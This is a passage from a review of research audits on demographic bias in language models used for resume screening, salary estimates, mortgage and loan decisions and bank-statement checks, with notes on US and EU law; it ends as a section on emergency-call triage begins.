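Only the 2023 model favoured white names or men. Seven of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, and nine of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women. Most of these gaps are smaller than the 2.1 points by which human employers favoured white names in the largest American field experiment, but Llama-3.1-8B's race gap and Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap are larger.

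Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as methods matured, brought them back to it. OpenAI's models fit that account, with race gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, so not every recent model has returned to neutrality. The before-and-after comparison also has only one "before" model.

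They also report that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would suggest a common cause. That pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.3 with that model and slightly below zero without it. Most of the later models that lean furthest towards women are not the ones that lean furthest towards Black applicants.

The GPT-oss-120b row looks unreliable. The model approved 13 percent of applications in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although the prompt and the postings were the same. No other model's approval rate differed by more than nine points between the two tests. Something other than the candidates' names probably changed between the runs.

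The published tables also pool men and women in the race test, so they cannot show whether Black men do worse than Black women. Another large audit found that they do. An, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned names to about 361,000 resumes in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). In the task, as described in a 2024 version of the paper, the model scores each resume from 0 to 100. In a summary for VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they report that leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage.

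### Higher salary estimates for men

Keita and colleagues asked five language models for a salary instead of a hiring decision. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and one each from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised resumes, with a male and a female version for white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American applicants. They kept work history, education and skills the same. Each model read every version in two personas: a regular recruiter working under time pressure, and a senior expert with standardised methods and training in fairness.

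In all ten combinations of model and persona, the average estimate was higher for the male versions. The difference ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the average for the female versions. It appeared within each of the six groups. Keita and colleagues repeated the analysis under 48 combinations of reasonable choices, such as whether to cap very high salaries, and the male average was higher every time.

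The male and female versions differ in the same descriptive wording in all six groups, so the groups are not independent evidence of the pattern. Even so, no model reversed it under either persona.

Race differences were much less consistent. When the models acted as the regular recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. On average, Asian versions of the resumes ranked highest and white and Native American versions lowest. The models also failed to recognise the last two groups most often, so the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a resume signals a minority background.

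### Is it the age of the models?

Gao and colleagues describe a change between model generations, and Keita and colleagues used mostly older models. Model generation can't fully explain the audits' different results, because GPT-4o-mini appears in both. It approved women 1.85 points more often in one and estimated higher salaries for men in the other.

The preference for women is older than the table suggests, since models from 2023 and early 2024 already favoured women on some tasks. An and colleagues describe an advantage for women in their summary, and the models they tested included GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family that favoured men in the yes-or-no test. Seven of the ten models tested in *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) showed significant bias against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. Gaebler and colleagues' audit of teaching applications, later published in *Behavioral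 Science & Policy*, also found moderate gender disparities.

The case that bias has changed between model generations is stronger for race, but it still depends on one old chat model and three text-matching models that performed a different task.

None of these audits covers a model released after April 2026. The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in Gao and colleagues' test are mostly the small, cheap versions. An employer who screens thousands of resumes might well choose those, but the results are weak evidence about the same companies' larger models.

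### Names and the words around them

The salary audit changed the descriptions of candidates as well as their names. In one of Keita and colleagues' examples, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". An employer could expect a technical lead to earn more for reasons unrelated to gender.

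To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the resumes and swapped the name lines (name, honorific and pronouns) between the man's and woman's versions, leaving the other wording unchanged. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they tested the remaining four models. The table shows the results for the regular recruiter as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions.

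| Model | Man's name line | Male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 n.s. | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

With the senior persona, the wording again raised the estimate in every model, but the name line raised it significantly only in Llama. Words such as "technical" and "decisive" therefore account for much of the overall gap. But in three models, a line giving a man's name still added more than one percent to the estimate under at least one persona.

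This resolves part of the conflict. GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates appeared to favour men, but with the wording held constant, a man's name line did not raise the estimate and may have lowered it slightly, so the estimates no longer contradict the model's yes-or-no answers. The DeepSeek results still conflict. The version that Gao and colleagues tested approved women more often, while the version that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher pay for a man's name line alone. The two versions may differ, or the same model may favour women for interviews and men in salary estimates.

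*Fragile preferences*, a study of how models choose between options, reports that Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons (64 percent), although the researchers had chosen names with no racial contrast. Because individual names can have an effect this large, auditors who test only a few names per group can mistake it for a group preference. Keita and colleagues guard against this by using large pools of names.

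### Interviews, pay and forced choices

Gerszberg and colleagues provide the best test of whether the direction of the bias depends on the question. They asked the same models three questions about the same resumes: whether to hire the person, how qualified the person was on a scale from 1 to 10, and what pay to offer. They asked each question separately, so no answer could influence another.

Across all the models, women were 14.46 percent more likely to get the job, and almost every model rated them as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The widest industry gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men.

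A single model can therefore show bias in opposite directions, so the opposite results don't require a change in models between studies. The cause is less clear. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias. "Do you hire this candidate?" looks more like such a test than a request for a pay figure does, and a model can also base its pay figure on text about what men and women actually earn. None of the audits tests this explanation directly.

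In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for twelve favourable decisions, including promotions, mortgages and university places. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman in 56.4 percent of 23,983 decisions. When the explicit gender field was removed, leaving only names as a cue, the share fell to 54.1 percent.

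The gap of almost 13 points between women and men isn't comparable with the gaps in the yes-or-no test, although it is far larger than all of them except Claude 3 Haiku's. A small preference changes a yes-or-no answer only for borderline candidates, but when a model has to pick one of two similar people, nearly every decision is close. For an evenly matched pair, adding just 0.26 to the woman's score would lead the model to pick her 56.4 percent of the time.

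In an earlier experiment that Rozado cites, models more often chose the woman when they compared two resumes, but came closer to parity when they rated resumes individually. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, in PeerJ Computer Science, uses the same design of paired CVs with swapped genders.

The preference for women also nearly disappeared when being chosen was bad for the person. In decisions such as layoffs and evictions, the models picked the man in 51.3 percent of cases. If they had judged women more favourably throughout, they should have picked men for these outcomes about as often as they picked women for promotions.

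Most individual models showed no significant difference between ethnicities in favourable decisions. In the pooled results, the models chose white candidates slightly less often, but this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the explicit ethnicity field.

The order of the two candidates mattered at least as much as gender. In the favourable decisions, the models chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 57.2 percent of the time. *Fragile preferences* also found that order generally had a stronger effect than gender or names. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore introduce a larger bias than the gender or name bias most audits look for.

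### The job posting and the prompt

A model's preference can change with the job advertisement, even for the same candidate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested this for Recruit, a Japanese recruitment company, in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Six small open models rated, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited candidates whose profiles explicitly stated their gender or race.

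Half of the 40 advertisements in the gender test used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged slightly lower than men under the competitive wording (6.72 against 6.85) and clearly higher under the cooperative wording (7.53 against 7.11). The change was much smaller for men than for women. The job titles also differed, with sales strategists in one set and patient-care coordinators in the other, but most of the change for women remained when the models saw only the description.

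The race test used 20 pairs of advertisements with identical titles. One version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, which can be coded ways of excluding outsiders. The figure for Black candidates fell from 8.45 to 6.25, while the figure for white candidates fell only from 7.16 to 6.16.

Scores fell more steeply under the exclusionary wording for candidates who aren't white, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi call a penalty. But Black candidates still scored slightly higher than white ones under that wording, and had led them by 1.29 points under the inclusive wording. Whether these models "favour Black candidates" depends largely on which advertisement an auditor uses, at least when the profile states race explicitly.

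The instructions given to the model also affect its salary estimates. Keita and colleagues asked for each salary again "based on the name only", although the model still received the full resume. The gap in favour of men grew in eight of the ten combinations. For Mistral as the regular recruiter, it rose from $2,088 to $4,846. The instruction may lead the model to rely on the name, so this is a stress test rather than a measure of bias in normal use. In most models, the persona changed salaries more than gender did. The senior expert's estimates were 7.2 percent higher than the regular recruiter's in Llama and 9.4 percent lower in Mistral.

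Prompts can also change which candidates are borderline. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked the models to give reasons, the models became 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire, depending on the cue and the rest of the prompt. Different candidates are borderline for a stricter model, so the gap in its decisions can change even if the effect of a name on its scores does not. Keita and colleagues cite another experiment in which realistic company context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

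Most published figures don't show how much such choices affect them. *Applications of Risk Science* surveys 28 sets of results from research on fairness in algorithmic hiring and finds that 21 give a single number with no margin of error. Even a margin of error would cover only chance variation within one design, not the difference between asking for a yes-or-no answer and asking for a salary.

### Hiring systems in use and the law

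Employers seldom use a bare model with a one-line prompt. A vendor's product may add instructions, filters and scoring rules to the model. The strongest public challenge to such a product so far is a lawsuit against Workday over its screening software. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that the software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

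The ruling lets the claims go forward but does not settle whether the software discriminated. Many of the models tested in the audits favour Black applicants and women, but this is not evidence about Workday's product, which may work quite differently. The audits by Gao and colleagues and by Keita and colleagues held age constant, so they provide no evidence about how models treat older workers.

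American discrimination law applies whether a person or a program selects candidates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said so in 2022 guidance, which the government withdrew in January 2025. But Wilson and Caliskan point out that the underlying laws did not change.

Their finding about Black men raises a harder legal problem. A system that rejects Black men could still look acceptable on gender and on race separately if it treats women, including Black women, well. In *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), a federal appeals court recognised that discrimination against a combination of race and gender may not be simply discrimination against one or the other. Later courts applied the decision inconsistently. In September 2024, California became the first state to protect such combinations explicitly.

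New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but Wilson and Caliskan describe a large gap in the law. The law exempts firms from disclosure if they use the tool alongside human decision-makers, and firms decide for themselves whether they qualify. A firm could therefore avoid disclosure even if its staff merely approve the tool's recommendations.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI for recruitment as high-risk. Kitahara and Yamaguchi list the resulting duties for providers as documented risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. They propose that a provider check the vocabulary of a job advertisement, run candidates from different groups through the model before publication, and flag any selection ratio below four fifths. Their results support testing each advertisement, since a model that passes with one may fail with another.

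Some evidence comes from commercial products. *Fairness Is Not Enough* covers about 400,000 candidates whom 60 assessment models evaluated for 26 employers. The selection ratios were 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic compared with white, and 0.98 for women compared with men. All pass the four-fifths rule. But the researchers work for the platform they studied. The developers also trained these models for specific jobs with fairness as a goal, so the result doesn't carry over to an employer who pastes resumes into a general chatbot. In Britain, an official audit of recruitment software found several fairness and privacy weaknesses and led to almost 300 recommendations.

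Equal treatment is worth little if a product can't judge applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* tested eight widely available AI platforms on resumes that didn't fit the job and on resumes stuffed with keywords. Several of the platforms that looked relatively unbiased failed to tell relevant experience from irrelevant. A model that gives everyone nearly the same score will easily pass a paired test. Gao and colleagues' prompt gives the job title but not the duties or required skills, so it is hard to check whether the models they tested can judge applicants.

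A gap in scores measured in the laboratory can't be converted into a number of lost jobs. A small shift in score is likely to affect only applicants near the cutoff, and how many there are depends on the vacancy and how many people apply. The number of lost jobs also depends on how many applicants state their pronouns or list community groups.

Finally, a recruiter may review the model's recommendations before deciding on an applicant. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Each saw two white men, two equally qualified men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and a weaker fifth candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants went along with the AI's bias unless it was obvious. Citing the same experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi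 report that people followed a moderately biased AI's recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

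## Proxies for group membership in anonymised resumes and loan files

An employer worried about the effect of names can delete them before the model reads the resume. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. A model can treat two groups differently only if it can tell who belongs to which.
2. Names, pronouns and explicit statements of race or gender are what give group membership away.
3. Whatever remains in the record is legitimate evidence about the applicant.

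A model that reads anonymised records can't be biased if all three conditions hold, but each fails in some cases. Deleting explicit cues can still shrink a gap between groups considerably.

### What remains after the names are gone

*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency. The letters already had placeholders in place of the applicants' names. The researchers changed every male word, such as "he" or "fraternity", into its female counterpart, so that all the letters seemed to describe women. They then trained three language models to guess the applicant's gender. One of them, DistilBERT, was right 99.9 percent of the time on the original letters and 63 percent of the time on the altered ones.

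They call DistilBERT's 63 percent accuracy well above chance, but 69 percent of the letters were about men, so a program that always answered "male" would have been right more often. A better measure is macro F1, which scores performance on each gender separately and averages the two. DistilBERT's macro F1 was 0.577. Always answering "male" would score 0.41, and guessing at random in proportion to the actual share of each gender would score about 0.5. The model answered "female" for 40 percent of the letters about women and 26 percent of those about men. With about 900 letters in the test set, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a weak signal of gender.

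Words such as "delightful" and "humanitarian" were associated with women, and "military" and "humble" with men. When the researchers masked the words most predictive of gender and retrained DistilBERT, its macro F1 fell only to 0.55. Llama 2's fell much further, to 0.408, which is the score of a model that predicts "male" every time. Its retraining probably failed, so this drop isn't evidence that masking removed the cues.

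These models only predicted gender, so the study can't show whether such faint cues affect selection decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested both prediction and selection on resumes in Singapore, with much stronger cues. The researchers generated 100 nameless resumes, each for a real job advertisement. They then made versions of each with the same qualifications and an added short section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. A version coded as an Indian man might list Tamil and the cricket team, and one coded as a Malay woman might list Malay and traditional dance. Five versions for each combination of four ethnicities and two genders made 4,000 resumes, plus the 100 originals.

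Models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, with macro F1 between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender nearly as well. They inferred ethnicity mostly from the languages listed. When the researchers removed the languages as well as the other details, Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Models inferred gender from the rest of the section. The gender score was 0.47 with languages alone and rose to 0.98 with activities, volunteering and hobbies.

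Eighteen models then compared each altered resume with its original, in both orders. Since the qualifications were the same, each version should have won half the time. The table shows how often the altered version won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Female-dominated | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
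| Neutral | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Every group gained from the extra section, but Chinese-coded resumes gained most in all three types of job. In a second task, the models scored each resume from 1 to 100. The average group reached the top score for a job only about 30 percent of the time, although every version should have tied. The best and worst groups differed by only about 6 points. Most of the variation was therefore instability, and a smaller part was directional bias. Asking the models for a short rationale did not reliably reduce either.

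The models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order. Chinese men most often came first, and Malay and Indian women were near the bottom. But every model was given the same five sets of details for each group, so the similarity may partly reflect those details. Tan and colleagues also chose details that were recognisable stereotypes, so real resumes may give weaker cues.

### When a relevant detail is also a proxy

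A robotics club may signal Chinese ethnicity and male gender in this experiment, but it may also signal technical skill. To remove that ambiguity, Tan and colleagues ran a test that added only the list of languages to the resume. Four models compared these versions with the originals for 98 jobs, none of which required a particular language. The Chinese-associated version did best in every model. GPT-5-mini preferred it to the original 89 percent of the time, 13.3 percentage points more often than it preferred the lowest-placed version. In a small Mistral model, the gap was 0.8 points.

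Tan and colleagues reasonably conclude that job relevance is unlikely to be the only explanation, but it may explain more than they allow. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could help a waiter or an account manager even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Both jobs are in the neutral category, where the gap was widest. Mandarin is less obviously useful to a civil engineer or a software engineer, and those jobs are in the male-dominated category, where a gap of 3.6 points remained.

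An employer who needs Mandarin can say so in the advertisement and test every applicant for it, including Malay applicants who speak it. If the job doesn't need Mandarin, it shouldn't count in an applicant's favour. Deleting the line would remove the proxy, but would also hide a relevant skill when the job does need Mandarin. The letters raise the same problem. "Leadership" was among the words whose removal shifted guesses away from "male", but a residency programme has good reason to consider whether an applicant has led a team.

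Neighbourhood income is harder to judge. In a segregated city it correlates with race, but a mortgage lender can argue that it is relevant because it may affect what the house would sell for if the borrower defaulted. That argument is much weaker for an unsecured loan, such as the $14,000 for credit-card debt in the invented loan file, because the lender has no house to sell.

A model can disadvantage a group without identifying who belongs to it. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, showed this with about two million American mortgage applications and a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model. Tenev randomly changed approvals to denials for Hispanic applicants until their denial rate had doubled, from 9.5 to about 19 percent, then trained the model to reproduce these decisions from financial details, property details and location, but not ethnicity.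 The model denied 17.3 percent of Hispanic applicants and 6.4 percent of others.

In a second test, Tenev placed the false denials in the neighbourhoods with the most Hispanic residents. The model was given only each property's county, a much larger area, but still reproduced much of the bias. Calculating each applicant's result under many different ethnicities and counties, then taking the average, worked fairly well as a remedy. But this also discards any legitimate information about risk that the county provides. A lender that uses tract income faces the same trade-off.

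### Mortgage audits that state the applicant's race

In 2023, American lenders denied 16.6 percent of Black applicants for conventional first-lien loans to buy a home, compared with 12.0 percent of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0 percent of Asian applicants and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures as background to its audit of language models.

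The figures are raw outcomes, unadjusted for differences in applicants' finances between groups. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found that observable risk factors explain most of the disparity in denials. Risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, however, reports gaps in access to loans between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same loan officer, but almost no gap in cost. These studies provide a rough baseline for human lending decisions, but neither is a randomised experiment like the ones on hiring.

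The first audits of language models gave the model the applicant's race directly. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used six versions of each of 1,000 real loan applications from 2022, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for the Black versions. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect.

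The model also proposed interest rates that were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher for Black applicants. The gaps in approvals and rates were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. That rate gap adds about $35,700 in interest to an average loan over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight proposed higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white ones, and five approved Black applicants less often. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74 percent of Black applicants, compared with nearly all white ones. Its responses for Black applicants often included the objection that race should play no part in the decision, which was rare in its responses for white applicants.

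Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, ran a similar test with 197 simulated applicants and five open models. With a full financial profile, every model set interest rates higher for Black applicants, by 5 to 32 basis points. Four of the five gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points they cite for human lenders after adjusting for similar factors. But when given only a credit score and a stated race, Command R set rates 97 basis points lower for Black applicants, which shows that the direction of a model's bias can depend on how much other information is in the file.

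These audits state the applicant's race in the loan file, which lenders don't do. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with distinctively Black or white names, the approval gap fell from 8.5 percentage points to 1.3, and the interest-rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 10. When they gave only a city, comparing the cities with the largest and smallest Black populations in each state, the interest-rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was not significant. Cook and Kazinnik also found smaller gaps when they used a college as a proxy for race.

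Bowen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 approved loans for which they knew the borrower's race and true credit score. The model's proposed rates showed no racial gap after adjustment for credit risk when the prompt left out race, but they were substantially higher for Black borrowers when the prompt included it. This is the best evidence for deletion, but it covers only interest rates and comes from files that consisted almost entirely of numbers, with no name, address or bank statement.

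### One application in two neighbourhoods

Agarwal and colleagues designed a test that includes the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood but not the applicant's race. They used real applications that lenders had denied in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. All came from census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) that were at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30 percent Asian. For each one, they looked for a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with the closest available income level. This produced 8,373 pairs.

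The two versions had the same applicant income, loan amount, debt and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). They differed only in the tract's minority percentage and its income relative to the metropolitan area. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters approved or denied each version under a plain prompt and three prompts with an added fairness instruction, for a total of 267,936 judgements.

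The table gives the denial rate for minority tracts minus the rate for white tracts, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group. The second column counts the combinations with a significant gap under the plain prompt.

| Model | Significant, of 15 | Plain prompt | Comply with the law | Ignore neighbourhood | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
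| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic tracts in New York. Llama-3.1-8B denied about 55 percent of the applications with the original tract and 34 percent with the white one. The averages give small samples the same weight as large ones. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers Llama-3.1-8B's average from 12.0 to 10.4 points, which is still large. The version of Llama trained further on financial text did only slightly better than the general one.

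The fairness instructions had mixed effects. Telling the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in one. Telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner also widened the gap in three. The most specific instruction, that neighbourhood demographics and tract characteristics must not influence the decision, more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's gap and reduced two others, but Qwen's rose by half a point. In the earlier audit, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the rate gap by about 60 percent, so an instruction that fails in one model may work in another.

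The size of these gaps needs careful interpretation, for several reasons.

The prompt states the minority percentage, so it is more like the audits that state race than like an ordinary loan file, which gives an address. The city test by Bowen and colleagues is closer to an ordinary loan file, and it found far smaller effects. The two studies used different models and outcomes, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from stating the percentage.

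Tract income also changes, since Agarwal and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 10 percent between the two tracts. If the white tracts were usually a little richer, some of the gap would reflect income. Changing one line at a time would have separated the two effects.

The prompt also omitted credit scores and savings, which public mortgage data don't include. Without them, a model may rely more on the neighbourhood. In four of the five models Cook and Kazinnik tested, adding financial details reduced the share of applicants whose rate changed with race. Lenders had denied every application in the sample, so it probably contains more borderline cases than a lender's normal intake.

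The models are also small, and the three general-purpose ones date from 2024. The researchers used a different chat format from the one those models were trained on, which could have weakened the effect of the fairness instructions in particular. These limitations don't account for a difference between two versions of the same application, but a figure such as 20.6 points is not an estimate of what a current commercial system would do.

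### Denial reasons and the next application

American lenders report why they denied a mortgage by choosing from nine standard codes: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, mortgage insurance denied, and other. They must also tell the applicant the specific principal reasons.

A lender's reason for denying a loan affects what the applicant does next. Suppose a lender denies a couple a mortgage. If the application was incomplete, they can send the missing payslip and try again within days. If their debts are too high, they can pay off the car or look for a cheaper house. If the problem is collateral, they might challenge the valuation or put down a larger deposit. A bad credit history may take a year or more to repair. If the reason is "other", they don't know what to change or dispute.

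Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the codes in pairs where the model had denied both versions. Each model usually gave more reasons for the minority-tract version. The increase was significant in 14 of the 15 combinations for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for the finance model, 12 for Mistral and 8 for Qwen. Mistral's decisions barely depended on the neighbourhood, so an audit of approval rates alone would have missed the differences in its reasons. For Hispanic tracts in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the same applications in white tracts. It cited "other" in 51.3 percent of the minority-tract denials and 7.7 percent of the white-tract ones.

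Some of the reasons had no basis in the file. The finance model cited credit history for 52.6 percent of denials in Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9 percent in the matching white tracts, although the prompt contained no credit history. A couple who believed that reason could spend a year repairing credit that was never part of their file. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same. It might have used the neighbourhood to predict the house's sale price, but that is the kind of inference fair-lending law is meant to scrutinise.

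The models' reasons often differed from the real lenders'. Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of codes that the model and the lender shared by the number that either had used. The average ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. In three of the four models, agreement was slightly lower for the minority-tract version, even though that was the application the lender had seen. Most of the extra reasons were therefore not ones the lender had given.

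Fairness instructions changed the reasons as well as the decisions. Under the instruction to comply with the law, Qwen gave minority tracts fewer specific reasons but cited "other" more often in all 15 combinations. Across the four models, the number of combinations with a significant excess of "other" for minority tracts rose from 20 to 35 under that instruction, and to 29 under the examiner role. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a general effect of anti-bias prompts, but their detailed results show that the count fell to 15 under the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood. But under that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 combinations.

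### Other people's names in a bank statement

Deleting an applicant's name from a loan file still leaves the names of the people who sent them money. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) built artificial bank statements and inserted deposits that were identical except for the sender. They then asked seven models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin.

The models listed deposits from people with English names 15.7 percent of the time, and deposits from people with Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names 74.0 percent of the time. Part of the difference came from the script. The models listed deposits with names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script 92.4 percent of the time, but only 52.9 percent of the time when the researchers wrote those names in Latin letters. The Latin-letter figure is the better guide to American bank statements, where other scripts are rare,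 and is still more than three times the figure for English names.

GPT-5.5 never listed a personal name written in Latin letters, whatever its origin, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed nearly all the non-English ones and 40 percent of the English ones. Each figure rests on only ten names. The wording of the question also matters, because almost any deposit "could" be foreign.

A loan officer might ask for more documents about a flagged deposit, so an applicant whose mother is called Fatima could face more questions than one whose mother is called Mary, although Toles and colleagues did not measure loan decisions. They reduced the average gap for personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 points by having models rate their confidence in each transaction and keeping only those with the top rating.

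These models are much newer than those in the mortgage audits, so the problem is not confined to old or small systems.

### US credit law in 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, national origin, sex and several other characteristics. Regulation B, the federal rule that sets out how the Act applies, included an "effects test" from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center. Under this test, as under the rules on adverse impact in hiring, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group (known as disparate impact), whatever the intent.

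On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule that removes the test, effective July 21. The rule states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Act.

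The change matters less for mortgages than for other loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate impact remains a basis for liability under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws. The largest effects are likely in unsecured loans, credit cards and car finance. The mortgage audits therefore concern loans that still have stronger federal protection than the invented $14,000 loan, for which protection has weakened.

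The distinction between intent and effect matters most for proxies. Choosing a neighbourhood variable in order to turn away Black applicants would be intentional discrimination, which the Act still forbids. A lender has no such intent if it gives a model an address and never learns that the model penalises certain areas. Without disparate-impact liability, that lender is much harder to challenge. A paired test could show that the model treats otherwise identical applications differently, but whether that counts as intentional discrimination by the lender is a separate legal question.

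Lenders have other duties that could expose the problem. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages, now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Agarwal and colleagues note that these frameworks focus on outcomes, so they could miss a model like Mistral, whose bias was in the reasons it gave. Regulation B also requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for a refusal, and an unexplained "other" comes close to breaching this rule.

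## Ambiguous evidence and the rating of security alerts

A security alert may report only a stranger near a door or a login at an odd hour, whereas a mortgage file consists mostly of figures that a lender can check. Somebody has to respond to the alert before the facts are known.

A language model can rate three kinds of alert. For an emergency call, it reads the transcript and assigns a priority, which affects how soon the police arrive. For a home camera, it processes video frames and recommends whether to call the police. For a computer network, it reads a record of unusual activity and either dismisses it or escalates it to an analyst.

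One hypothesis is that group cues shift ratings more in ambiguous alerts, where the evidence of danger is weak, than in clear ones. This could happen because the model fills gaps in the record with whatever it associates with the group, or because the cue has a small constant effect that changes the answer only in borderline cases, as in the yes-or-no hiring tests.

### Eleven models and fifteen emergency calls

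The main evidence comes from *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). American call centres already use AI to help sort non-emergency calls, but using models to classify emergency calls is still mostly a research proposal. Guey and colleagues wrote 15 imaginary calls to 911, the American emergency number. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, rated them on a scale adapted from one that American dispatchers use.

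| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OMEGA | No officer needed |
| 2 | ALPHA | Routine follow-up, not urgent |
| 3 | BRAVO | Past crime, or possible danger that nobody witnessed |
| 4 | DELTA | Crime in progress or just over, officers needed immediately |
| 5 | ECHO | Rare, immediate danger that needs specialised responders |

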